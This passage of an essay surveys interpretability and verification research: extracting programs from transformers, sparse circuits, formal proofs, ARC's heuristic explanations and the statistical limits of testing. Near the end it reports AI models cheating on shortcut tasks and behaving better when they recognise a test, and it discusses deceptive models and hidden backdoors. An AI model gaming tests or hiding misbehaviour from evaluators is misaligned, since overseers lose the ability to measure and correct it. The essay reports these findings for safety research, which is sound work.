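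The three failed algorithmic tasks were adding binary numbers, copying strings with repeated symbols, and deciding whether a string contains an even number of 1s. Very short programs in ordinary programming languages can do all three, but the transformers had learned something else. The model for the even-number task was right 94% of the time on strings of up to 50 symbols and 63% on the longest strings. A faithful explanation of this model has to reproduce its mistakes too, so it may have to be much longer than a program that performs the task correctly.

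The method failed on some models that made no mistakes in the tests. It had worked for models that handled brackets nested up to two, four and twelve deep, but a model for depth three depended on layer normalisation in a way that a fixed constant could not replace. The rule for nested brackets is a short description of this model's behaviour on every tested input, but how the model applies the rule remains unexplained.

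Huang and colleagues also tested six models that were almost perfect on inputs of up to 50 symbols but did badly on the longest ones. They looked for programs that matched these models only up to length 50, and succeeded for three of them. For the other three, replacing layer normalisation still destroyed the match almost completely. Good performance across a limited range of inputs therefore does not show that a model uses an algorithm this method can extract.

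Whether a program can be extracted also depends partly on the random seed. Huang and colleagues trained ten models for each of the eight successful tasks, changing only the seed, and extracted programs from 56 of the 80. All ten models for the most frequent letter task yielded the same program, but only one of the ten counting models yielded any. The link between generalisation and decompiling has exceptions. Three models that copied strings generalised but could not be decompiled, while two models for the interleaved strings were decompiled but did not generalise.

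### Sparse language models

Huang and colleagues did not apply their method to language models. Researchers have mostly explained language models one behaviour or one output at a time.

The clearest explanations come from models that researchers trained to be easy to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers to predict Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

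They then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could perform it with every other part of the model fixed at its average activity. A circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, which means giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

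Gao and colleagues interpreted three circuits by hand, with about a day of work on each. One circuit determines whether a string in the code should end with a single or a double quotation mark. In the first layer, one neuron detects opening quotation marks and another records which type it is. Later, an attention head finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string, so the model can produce the matching mark. The complete circuit has only nine connections.

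Another circuit determines how many square brackets are needed to close a list. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, and a high average means that one list is inside another. From this, Gao and colleagues predicted that very long lists, unlike those used to find the circuit, would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The full model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

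But these explanations cover only part of what the components do. The main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which the circuit uses nine. The main components of the bracket circuit have 283 connections, of which the simplified diagram shows four. The other connections may matter for other text, and a program for the whole model would have to account for them too.

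Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them ever to match the most capable models. The researchers tried linking a sparse model to an ordinary one, so that changes to a readable signal in the sparse model carry over to the ordinary model. In two early tests, these changes shifted the ordinary model's predictions in the expected direction.

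*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, which is not true of ordinary models.

### Taking ordinary language models apart

Anthropic's circuit tracing, published in 2025, works on ordinary language models, including commercial ones. It approximates the model's MLP layers with simpler functions built from features, then graphs how these features led to the output for a given prompt. Gao and colleagues credit the method with explaining a variety of behaviours, but they note that it does not fully explain why attention heads attend where they do, and that the general connections between features are so noisy that researchers need a separate graph for each prompt. The method therefore does not produce a single program that covers every input.

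The graphs also describe the approximation, which may compute its results differently from the model. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues argue in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) that this makes it hard to edit a model precisely or predict how it will behave on different kinds of text. Their alternative, parameter decomposition, divides up the model's own weights. It is a step towards the more orderly description of a network that Bushnaq hoped for in the 2023 debate with Segerie.

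The method writes each weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices, each made by multiplying one column of numbers by one row. Software adjusts these pieces until they meet three conditions:

- together, they add up to the original weights
- on any given input, the model needs as few of them as possible
- removing any combination of the unneeded pieces leaves the output almost unchanged.

The last condition is hard to test, because a thousand unneeded pieces have $2^{1000}$ possible combinations. An earlier version of the method, described in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), tried random combinations. Bushnaq and colleagues instead search for the combination that does the most damage. In a forum post, also called *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, they write that this stricter test casts some doubt on circuits found by other methods. Their search may still miss a more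 harmful combination, so it does not provide a worst-case guarantee.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Many of the pieces had a clear role, and some attention behaviours were spread over several heads. They traced how the model closes brackets and chooses between words such as "his" and "her". They also rewrote by hand the part of the model involved in predicting emotions, and the model's behaviour changed as they expected.

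This method shortens the explanation of any one output, which needs only a few pieces, but it does not shorten the complete description. A matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns holds a million numbers, and each piece of it takes 2,000 numbers to write down. More than 500 pieces therefore take up more space than the matrix, and the method allows more than 1,000. An auditor who wants to cover every input still has to consider every piece.

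### Short programs for simple tasks

The result for the task of finding the most frequent letter is evidence against judging complexity by file size. The four-layer model has about four times as many weights as the one-layer model, and its exact translation is almost 300,000 times as long, yet the same three lines describe both. For these models, the length of the explanation depends on the task and what the model has learned about it, not on the number of weights.

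But the researchers chose tasks that a short program can perform. None of the models they turned into whole programs had to store a lot of facts or learn the many exceptions in a human language. Huang and colleagues think a simple RASP program is unlikely to describe a whole language model, because the training data are so varied, covering both grammar and world knowledge. They think such a model might still contain short programs for particular tasks, such as copying a phrase from earlier in the text. Gao and colleagues expect their method to produce extremely large circuits for complex behaviour in more capable models, and consider it possible that such models perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

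## Does a long explanation help if machines check it?

The critics' third premise is that people can check only short explanations. Computers can check very long ones if they are formal proofs, in which each line must follow from earlier lines by one of a few fixed rules. One rule, for example, goes from "A" and "if A, then B" to "B". The checking program looks up the earlier lines and confirms that the rule fits. A longer proof takes more time to check, but the program stays the same size. Tegmark (2025) put that size at 300 lines of Python in a short talk, *Provably Safe AI*.

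### The proof of an operating-system kernel

The best-known example is seL4, the small operating-system kernel whose verification Tegmark and Omohundro called gargantuan. Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported in 2009 that they had proved its C code does only what its specification allows. The code has about 8,700 lines and the proof about 200,000, or about 23 lines of proof per line of code. The work took about 20 person-years, with 11 spent on the proof itself and the rest on reusable tools and libraries.

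Nobody has to read the 200,000 lines of proof, because a program called Isabelle checks them. But people still have to read the specification, which has about 4,900 lines, more than half as many as the code. The specification is easier to follow than the code because it describes what the kernel does and leaves out most of how it does it, but a mistake in it would carry over into the verified kernel. The proof also assumed that the hardware, the compiler and about 600 lines of assembly code worked correctly.

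If verifying 8,700 lines takes 11 person-years, verifying a program of 20 million lines, roughly the scale Olah had in mind, would take about 25,000. The labor of writing proofs was therefore a more serious limit than their length. AI has started to remove that limit. By 2026, AI systems were writing long proofs, in both mathematics and software, that computers then checked.

### Verified code written by AI

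Tegmark wants people to write only the specification, while an AI system writes both the program and the proof. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues tested nine language models on this in *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025). In one task, the program must add two binary numbers stored as lists of digits. The specification defines which number a list represents and requires the result to represent the sum of the two inputs, but it gives no method for adding. The models usually had five attempts per task and saw the checker's error messages after each failure.

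The tasks used three systems for writing programs with machine-checked proofs: Dafny, Lean, and Verus, which is for programs in the language Rust.

| System | Best single model | Solved by at least one of the nine |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% | 82.2% |
| Verus (Rust) | 30.9% | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% | 26.8% |

Tegmark quotes the success rates in the last column (82%, 44% and 27%). Tegmark also mentions a rise from 68% to 96% in a year, but this is for an easier task, which *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) calls "annotation completion". The program already exists, and the model only has to restore the missing hints that Dafny needs to complete the proof. The 68% was one model's score in June 2024, while the 96% combines the successes of several models. The best single model in 2025 scored 89%.

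Progress since then has been fast. No model in the 2025 experiment scored above about 15% on VERINA, a set of Lean tasks. *Eureka* (2026) lists four AI agent systems that prove at least 84.7% of them, although the set-ups differ. Another agent, described in *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026), solved 100 software-verification tasks under the benchmark's rules. Excluding solutions that used disallowed axioms (an axiom is a statement that a proof assumes without argument) reduced the count to between 89 and 96, depending on the settings. An auditor therefore has to check which axioms a proof uses as well as whether its steps are valid.

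A valid proof can also establish the wrong property. In a sample of successful solutions, Bursuc and colleagues found that about 9% had specifications that were too weak and another 15% had specifications that translated the originals poorly. A sorting specification is too weak, for example, if it requires only that the output be in order, because a program that always returns an empty list meets it. The researchers also had to block tricks such as replacing a requirement with "true".

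Most of the tasks need fewer than 100 lines of code, and success fell as solutions got longer. Every task came with an exact specification, so the results don't show whether AI could write out the kind of skill that Cheng illustrates with Cook Ding. Tegmark conjectures that as networks become more intelligent, they can express a larger share of their knowledge as code. Cats can't code at all, and people can write down a modest part of what they know. But the amount of knowledge that networks can't express could still grow. If a network's knowledge increases tenfold and the share it can express rises from 50% to 80%, that amount quadruples.

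### An untrusted model as programmer

Joar Skalse, who wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* with Dalrymple and others, suggests a similar idea with a weaker requirement in *Using (Uninterpretable) LLMs to Generate Interpretable AI Code*. A model nobody understands could write a program that people understand, and the program would then do the task. People can trust a chess move that is hard to judge on its own if they understand the program that chose it. A language model could also write an expert system for medical advice, and someone might then verify that no input makes the system recommend homeopathy.

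Skalse argues that if no understandable program can do a company director's job, nobody can fully interpret a network that does it either. A commenter turned this into a comparison between explaining a given network and writing any program that performs about as well, together with an explanation of it. Writing a new program and explaining it can't be harder, because the original network with its explanation would count as a solution. The argument is valid, but both problems could still be impossible.

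Other commenters doubted that understandable programs could do the most interesting tasks. One suggested that intelligence might be too detailed and messy for anyone to understand except in outline, and another expected piles of rules to break on edge cases. Skalse replied that expert systems took far too much labour to build, but were not necessarily weak. IBM's Watson, a question-answering system, took a large team four years to build, whereas many language models working together could put 1,000 years of work into a program over a weekend.

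This is a good answer to the historical record of expert systems, but length becomes a problem again, because a program that represents 1,000 years of work could easily be too long for people to read. If they rely on a proof instead, they again need an exact specification. Skalse also acknowledges that the model must not hide a backdoor that people would fail to notice. Verified code has an advantage over merely readable code here, because a proof removes this worry for the properties it covers.

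Parts of the program can remain unreadable. For chess, a commenter proposed combining an ordinary search procedure with a network that evaluates positions. Language models could write 1,000 short functions to detect features such as whether White still has both bishops. The network could be smaller if it took these features as inputs, which would leave less of the system to interpret. Skalse agreed that some uninterpretable parts would probably be necessary in practice.

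### Including the world in the proof

Proving that a machine never hurts anyone requires facts about the outside world, unlike proving that a program adds correctly. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore combine a world model, a specification, and a verifier that produces the certificate.

Suppose a neural network controls a water heater and reads the temperature once a minute. The specification is that the water never gets hotter than 90°C. According to the world model, the heater warms the water by at most 2 degrees a minute, and the water never warms up while the heater is off. Engineers add a final step that switches the heater off for the next minute whenever the reading is above 88.

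The proof has two cases. If the reading is 88 or lower, the water can reach at most 90 before the next reading. If the reading is above 88, the heater is off and the water gets no hotter. Water that starts at 90 or below therefore never exceeds 90, whatever the network does. The proof holds only for the world model, so it would offer no protection if someone installed a second heater.

Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to cover every effect that matters to the specification, and to err on the side of caution by giving bounds such as "at most 2 degrees". They also accept guarantees weaker than a proof, such as an upper limit on the probability of harm. They use the history of bridges as an analogy for the benefits of theory. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but a deeper understanding of engineering later reduced failures to less than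 0.4% per decade.

### Would verified systems be good enough?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained the popular Python testing tool Hypothesis, likes formal verification but thinks some of its supporters claim too much. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds points out, as Dickson does, that someone has to show that the world model matches reality, and would rather people spent the time identifying the specific dangers a system poses.

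Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that explicitly written software can outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best. Developers should use such software where it works, but they will still use trained models for the rest and will have to deal with the risks. Restricting AI to harmless tools would not last, because anyone could turn a tool into an agent by asking it for the best next action, carrying out the answer automatically and repeating.

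Dalrymple and colleagues think that systems with guarantees could remain competitive, and Skalse would accept some loss of performance in return for transparency. The water heater shows how this could work, since the network keeps making the decisions and engineers verify only the last step. But this relies on a simple rule that keeps the water safe, and medical advice has no such rule. The evidence so far favours Hatfield-Dodds on replacing the network altogether. MIPS and similar tools extracted programs only for simple tasks, so their results give little reason to expect verified software to match a language model at translation or conversation.

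### Explanations for computers, without proof

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) keeps the trained model and gives up on both readable explanations and proofs. ARC considers provable guarantees for large networks unworkable in the long term because worst-case errors compound. Proving that something has no pattern is also generally hard. For example, nobody has proved that zeros make up a tenth of the digits of π, although mathematicians fully expect that they do.

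ARC's alternative is a *heuristic explanation*, which assumes there is no pattern until someone points one out. For π, the best guess is then one tenth, and it changes if somebody later finds a pattern in the digits. Likewise, a heuristic explanation assumes that a network's small errors mostly cancel, whereas a proof has to allow for their worst combination. For the models that find the largest of four numbers, ARC's heuristic estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than Gross and colleagues' proofs did.

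The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes how this could make a model safe. Software would record each new structure that forms in the model's weights during training, and use these records to estimate how often the model will cause a catastrophe. Further training would then reduce the estimate. Because the estimate is calculated from the weights, it might reveal a danger too rare to show up in tests.

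### How surprising is it, given the explanation?

ARC uses *surprise accounting* to judge heuristic explanations. An event with probability p has a surprise of $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, so a coin landing heads has 1 bit. The total for an explanation is

$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise that remains given the explanation}.$$

A better explanation has a lower total. ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. The circuit's two halves process the same inputs, and a final OR gate combines their results. The circuit looks random, yet it outputs "true" for all 256 possible input combinations.

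| What someone has noticed | Bits in the explanation | Bits that remain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a matching pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, wherever one half has an AND, the other has an OR | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each output is as unpredictable as a coin toss. An OR gate gives "true" for three of its four possible inputs, so noticing that the final gate is an OR reduces the surprise of each output to $\log_2(4/3)$, or about 0.415 bits. The pattern of NOT gates takes 15 bits to state and saves only slightly more than that. But together with the pattern of ANDs and ORs, it shows that the two halves always give opposite results. One of those results is always "true", so the final OR gate always outputs "true".

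The last explanation is also a proof, but heuristic explanations don't have to be. Surprise accounting measures an explanation's length and accuracy on the same scale. It also handles memorised facts reasonably, since a lookup table counts as a good enough explanation if no other has a lower total. A full explanation of a language model may therefore include an enormous table.

The bit counts depend on which options one considers possible. The final gate adds only 1 bit if we assume it had to be either an AND or an OR. If it could have been any of the 16 possible two-input gates, it would add 4 bits. The Alignment Research Center's *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* describes surprise accounting as an informal framework that still lacks many details.

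### Does every striking pattern have a reason?

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) plan assumes that useful explanations exist. It relies on the mathematician Timothy Gowers's principle that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, mathematicians would expect to find out why. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* states this idea as a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, which never give the same output for two different inputs.

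In a circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits, the coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. With n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit scrambles its inputs randomly, each of these has about a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so we would expect about 1,000 such outputs. The chance of getting none is about $e^{-1024}$, or $10^{-445}$.

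The conjecture states that there is a fast checking program with two properties:

- for every circuit with the coincidence, some explanation of moderate length makes the checker accept it
- for 99% of random circuits, no explanation does.

"Moderate length" means at most a fixed power of the circuit's size. If the checker had to reject every circuit without the coincidence, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most computer scientists think is false. ARC avoids this by letting the checker accept some circuits that lack the coincidence, so an accepted explanation doesn't prove that the circuit has it. The 99% figure also applies to random circuits, whereas an auditor checks a trained model, which is far from random and might even contain hidden behavior.

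The conjecture also does not imply that people could read the explanations. The Alignment Research Center expects their length to be roughly proportional to the size of the circuit, so the explanation of a model with a trillion weights might contain about a trillion numbers.

The personal notes *refuting NCP* dispute the principle, predicting that it holds for many compressible systems but not in general. *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture* shows that, under a plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself, so evidence against those versions would also count against the conjecture or the assumption. ARC thinks the conjecture, if true, probably can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics.

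### A model with 432 parameters

*AlgZoo*, published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in January 2026, is a collection of models with 8 to 1,408 parameters for testing whether anyone can fully explain even a tiny network. The models ARC has studied longest find the position of the second-largest number in a list. To explain a model's success, researchers must estimate its accuracy from the weights alone, without extrapolating from a sample of inputs.

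The smallest model they describe has 10 parameters and receives two numbers, $x_0$ and $x_1$. Its answer depends on whether $a_0x_0 - a_1x_1$ is positive or negative. The two positive coefficients, $a_0$ and $a_1$, take different values in each of six regions of the input space. In four regions, it is enough to know which coefficient is larger. In the other two, the coefficients have to be almost equal, and they match to about one part in 2,048. The researchers calculated from this that the model should be wrong about once in 13,000 inputs, which is very close to the measured rate. The explanation takes about 40 bits:

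- 14 bits for the signs of the parameters and the sizes of four of them
- 4 bits for which coefficient is larger in each of the four regions
- 22 bits for the two close matches, at 11 bits each.

The number of regions grows exponentially with depth, so this method soon becomes too slow. For a model with 32 parameters and three input numbers, the researchers used approximate symmetries to reduce the work, and they think they more or less understand the model.

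The next model they worked on seriously has 432 parameters, takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3% of the time. They found out roughly what 5 of its 16 neurons do. One tracks the largest number so far, excluding the most recent. This gave them the idea for a 22-neuron network that they built by hand, which is right 99% of the time. But most of the trained model's other 11 neurons have many connections, and the researchers could not use what they knew to estimate its accuracy well. They would consider it a major breakthrough to match the accuracy of random testing with the same amount of computation.

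Gross and colleagues' models are about 19 times as large, yet a two-step explanation was enough to prove them right on about 95% of inputs. ARC's standard is stricter than a lower bound on accuracy, which can leave a lot unexplained.

### Networks with random weights

ARC has had more success with untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) studies networks with only MLP layers and random weights, and estimates their average output over random inputs.

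The usual method runs the network on many inputs and averages the outputs. ARC instead calculates how the distribution of values changes from layer to layer. For a single ReLU whose input follows a standard bell curve, the calculated average output is $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.399. An average of 10,000 random samples would typically be off by about 0.006. In a full network, the values are no longer exactly bell-shaped after the first layer, so ARC's method also tracks the most important deviations from that shape.

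The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports tests on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons. The best versions of ARC's method were more accurate than sampling for the same amount of computation, and sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the computation for the same accuracy. The advantage was even greater for rare outputs. Sampling N inputs reveals almost nothing about events much rarer than one in N, but with similar computation, ARC's method sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N to within 30%.

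These methods depend on the weights being random. Training creates specific patterns that the methods don't track, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has not yet extended them to trained networks in general, although its *Competing with sampling* reports progress on trained networks with two layers. AIcrowd, which organised a contest with ARC to find better methods, notes that the existing ones break down as networks get deeper. ARC also reports that, in earlier tests on small language models, a method inspired by heuristic explanations estimated the probability of rare outputs better than plain sampling, but no better than methods that search for inputs that trigger those outputs.

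### Doubts from inside ARC

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left very sceptical of its plan. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, Matolcsi points out that some of a model's behaviour has no explanation inside the model. For example, a language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because the words appear together in its training text. An explanation has to include this as a brute fact. But if it can also include "the model behaves well when asked to" as a brute fact, it will fail to reveal when a model behaves well only to gain trust.

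Matolcsi also worries about wasted effort. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity explains both. A program looking for the best explanation might spend its time rediscovering Newton's theory and never get to the parts that matter for deception.

In 2026, a researcher who had returned to ARC replied that its position had changed. ARC now accepts brute facts only about the data and wants to explain everything the model computes from them. A method that favours simple facts could adopt "Obama follows Barack", which is a simple fact about text, but would not adopt "the model always behaves well", which is about as complicated as the model itself. ARC also no longer plans to choose which behaviours to explain. For a model with a trillion parameters, it hopes for one explanation of about the same size that helps answer any typical question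 about the model.

This makes the plan clearer and easier to test, but also more ambitious, and the model with 432 parameters shows that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) is still far from achieving it. ARC acknowledges that it does not fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to turn structure in a model into better estimates, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". Matolcsi says people at ARC usually gave the ambitious plan a 10–20% chance of success, much higher than Matolcsi would. Paul Christiano calls the work "an ambitious bet" in *Returning to ARC*, which announces Christiano's return as executive director.

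### Writing the specification and finding the explanation

Length alone would not stop a computer from checking an explanation as large as the model. A model with a trillion 16-bit parameters takes up 2 terabytes, a hundredth of the size of Heule, Kullmann and Marek's machine-checked proof about Pythagorean triples. But people would still have to define what the explanation should establish, and nobody has a formal definition of aligned behaviour.

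ARC's estimates also need an exact definition of catastrophe, though the definition can be slow to apply. In one candidate that Matolcsi describes, a weaker model that people trust has plenty of time to judge each action of a stronger model. This would be too slow for everyday use, but it would give the calculation a precise target. The result would be only as good as the weaker model's judgement, and nobody has fully explained that network either. The Alignment Research Center post calls the question of what to align models to the most neglected part of the agenda.

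Someone also has to find the explanation. A checker catches false steps in a formal proof, even if its source is untrusted, but heuristic explanations don't have this protection. Someone could make a dangerous model look safe by pointing out only the patterns that lower the estimated risk, even if every pattern was real. ARC lists this kind of cherry-picking as an unsolved problem.

In the worst case, an outside auditor who receives only a model's finished weights may be unable to find an explanation that a computer could easily check, even if one exists. Most cryptographers believe that software can scramble any program so thoroughly that nobody with realistic computing power can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. ARC therefore wants to record a model's structure while training creates it.

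## What can an incomplete explanation support?

An auditor who can't get a complete explanation, even one meant for a computer, can settle for one that covers only some inputs, or one that covers all of them but is wrong about a few.

### Explaining one region of inputs

A bank's customer may only want to know why a model refused one loan, and whether a slightly higher income would have changed the answer. Rao calls an explanation local if it has to match the model only on inputs near a chosen one. For the same error limit, the shortest local explanation is never longer than the shortest global one, because an explanation that matches the model everywhere also matches it in each region. The local one can be far shorter. For example, the model that refuses every request except a 128-bit password has the exact explanation "always refuse" in any region that does not contain the password.

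Rao also tries to calculate the explanation length for an L-Lipschitz function, whose output changes by at most L times the distance between two inputs. According to the theorem, a region of radius r needs only about $\log(Lr/\delta)$ bits for an error of at most δ. In the first of the proof's two cases, r is at most δ/L. Every output in the region is then within δ of the output at the centre, so that one number is a good enough explanation. This is correct, but such regions are tiny. With L = 1 and an error of 0.1, the radius is at most 0.1. Changing every pixel of a 28-by-28 image at the centre by one step on the usual 256-level brightness scale moves the image outside the region. Covering all possible images would take more than $10^{1400}$ such regions.

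Rao divides a larger region into small pieces and describes a program that finds the piece containing the input and returns the number stored for it. But the proof does not count the bits needed to store these numbers, and there can be about $(Lr/\delta)^d$ numbers for d input variables, so the bound fails. If the theorem were true, every smooth function would have a very short explanation, because a large enough region contains every input. But functions made of unrelated bumps have no such explanation.

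The structure of ReLU networks is a better reason to expect short local explanations. In a region of inputs where no ReLU switches on or off, the network is linear, so 785 numbers (one weight per pixel and one constant) exactly describe a classifier's score for a 28-by-28 image.

The inputs that occur in practice may also be much less varied than all possible inputs. In Rao's example, each input has 1,000 measurements, but the inputs lie close to a 10-dimensional surface, so the exponent in the upper bound drops from 1,000 to 10. But an attacker can choose an input far from that surface.

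A set of local explanations that covers every input, together with a rule for choosing among them, is a complete explanation of the model, so it cannot be shorter than K(f), up to a constant. A single local explanation supports a guarantee only if something, such as a filter, keeps the model's inputs inside the region it covers.

### A theorem about regulation

Rao also draws a conclusion for lawmakers. The theorem states that no regulatory framework can have all three of these:

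- unrestricted AI capabilities
- explanations that people can understand
- negligible error in those explanations.

In the proof, k is the length of the longest explanation people can understand. If the law does not restrict capabilities, K(f) has no upper bound, so some models will have a K(f) far above k. By the Complexity Gap Theorem, every explanation of length k or less will be wrong about such a model on at least one input.

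So far, this is the earlier theorem with new names. The new result needs a proof that the error is more than negligible. Rao writes that the error becomes non-negligible as the gap between K(f) and k widens, but relies on the earlier bound on worst-case error, which does not depend on the gap. For a program that checks a random million-bit password, the gap would be enormous, yet "always refuse" would still be wrong on only one input. The theorem holds for the worst-case error of a yes-or-no classifier, but it establishes nothing about average error, and the bound may be tiny for a chatbot.

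The theorem also equates capability with complexity. A legal limit on K(f) might allow AlphaZero, whose rules and training code are short, and ban a useless model that recites random numbers. Regulators could not enforce a high limit, because under Chaitin's theorem they could not prove that a particular model exceeds it.

Rao sees three options for regulators: limit the complexity of models, set standards for how much error an explanation may have, or stop requiring that people understand the explanation. Rao also recommends stricter error limits for riskier uses, and different explanations for different purposes, since auditors and customers need different things. This advice is sensible but does not depend on the theorem. Rao suspects that the EU's AI Act contradicts itself by requiring high-risk systems to be both accurate and transparent enough for users to interpret their output. But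 the wording Rao quotes requires "sufficient transparency", which is much less than an explanation without errors.

### What 10,000 tests can show

An explanation that is occasionally wrong can still support a claim about how often it is wrong. Suppose researchers have a short program that is meant to match a model. They compare the two on 10,000 inputs, drawn at random from the kind the model will receive in use, and find no mismatch. If the program and the model in fact differ on a share p of such inputs, the chance of this clean result is

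$$(1-p)^{10{,}000} \approx e^{-10{,}000\,p}.$$

The chance of a clean result equals 5% when the mismatch rate p is about 0.0003, or 0.03%. If the true rate were higher, a clean result would occur less than one time in twenty, so the researchers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.03%. But a popular model may answer a billion queries, and 0.03% of a billion is 300,000, so the test does not rule out 300,000 mismatches, although the true number could be zero.

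More tests lower the limit only in proportion to their number:

| Inputs tested without a mismatch | Limit on the mismatch rate (95% confidence) | Mismatches this allows in a billion queries |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 3,000 |
| 100 million | 0.000003% | 30 |
| 3 billion | 0.0000001% | 1 |

A program that only just met Huang and colleagues' standard of 90% agreement would be wrong about 100 million out of a billion queries.

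Suppose somebody also proves that the short program never gives a dangerous answer. The model can then give one only where it differs from the program, so the limit on mismatches is also a limit on dangerous answers. Researchers could get the same limit without any explanation by checking 10,000 of the model's answers for danger. The explanation helps because deciding whether an answer is dangerous often takes an expert, while a computer can compare the two outputs. A computer can feasibly compare a billion pairs, which is far more answers than any group of experts could judge.

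### When use differs from testing

The calculation assumes that the inputs the model receives in use come from the same distribution as the test inputs. Suppose the explanation fails only on questions in Welsh, and one test input in 10,000 is in Welsh. A random sample of 10,000 test inputs has a 37% chance of containing none. If the developer then launches the model in Wales and a fifth of the queries are in Welsh, the explanation will be wrong for 200 million of the next billion queries.

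Testing can still bound the mismatch rate in use if there is a limit on how much the inputs change. If no input is more than ten times as common in use as in testing, the mismatch rate can rise at most tenfold, to 0.3%. In the Welsh example, the factor is 2,000. There is no useful limit for an attacker, who can keep sending an input that random testing would almost never include.

A model that can recognise tests causes the same problem less obviously. Test inputs often contain clues that they are tests, and the model's output can depend on these clues. Even a very large sample may then include hardly any of the inputs that matter.

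*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports very tentative results from a forum user's experiment on two of Anthropic's models. The task tempted the models to cheat by taking a shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line made little difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. Testing Fable 5.2 only with the line would underestimate how often it cheats without the line by a factor of about five.

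Anthropic ran into this problem before it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, the rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests unexpectedly fell to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action in order to pass. Anthropic's researchers took the difference between the model's internal activity on two prompts, one that suggested a test and one that didn't, and used it as a "steering vector". When they subtracted this vector from the model's activity during the tests, it misbehaved about 8% of the time.

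A rate of 0% would have given a misleadingly low limit, however many tests Anthropic had run. The 8% is also inexact, because steering only partly suppressed the model's awareness of the tests and because, as the DeepMind team points out, it is hard to rule out that a change in behaviour is a side effect of the steering.

### Studying models from the top down

The researchers who corrected the Sonnet 4.5 test understood little of how the model worked. In AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that most research on the inside of models should also proceed without tracing every detail, just as meteorologists do not follow every molecule in the atmosphere and psychologists do not explain behaviour neuron by neuron. Hendrycks and Hiscott would study representations, which are patterns of activity across many neurons. Researchers find the pattern that goes with a property such as honesty, then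 measure, strengthen or suppress it. Hendrycks and Hiscott report that this approach has made models more honest and harder to attack, and has removed dangerous knowledge from them.

Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the field should plan on the assumption that mechanistic interpretability will not work out. They base this partly on past results. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a classifier. In a 2020 test, the maps barely changed when researchers set some of the network's layers to random values, so they could not have shown much of what the network had learned. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components that a 70-billion-parameter model used for a single task, and these components performed worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

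Potts considers this kind of verdict unfair and lists advances that came from interpretability, including a record-setting image classifier in 2013 and improvements to vision transformers. These advances show that looking inside a model can help engineers improve it, but they are not evidence that looking inside can show that a model is safe.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that single components reveal little because models often keep most of their behaviour after losing whole layers. The evidence is mixed, since LLaMA-3.1-8B kept most of its general knowledge after losing half its layers, but not its skill at mathematics. Hendrycks and Hiscott's objection about edge cases also applies to the top-down approach, because a pattern that tracks honesty on ordinary prompts is a summary that may fail on the rare prompts where honesty matters most.

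### Evidence that does not add up to reliability

Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's interpretability team, once thought that interpretability was the only realistic way to get highly reliable safeguards, because faking its internal activity would be much harder for a deceptive model than saying what people want to hear. Nanda (2025) gives up this view in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* and expects no current research, on the inside of models or on their behaviour, to produce highly reliable safeguards for superintelligent systems. Nanda suggests a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe as a rough definition of "highly reliable".

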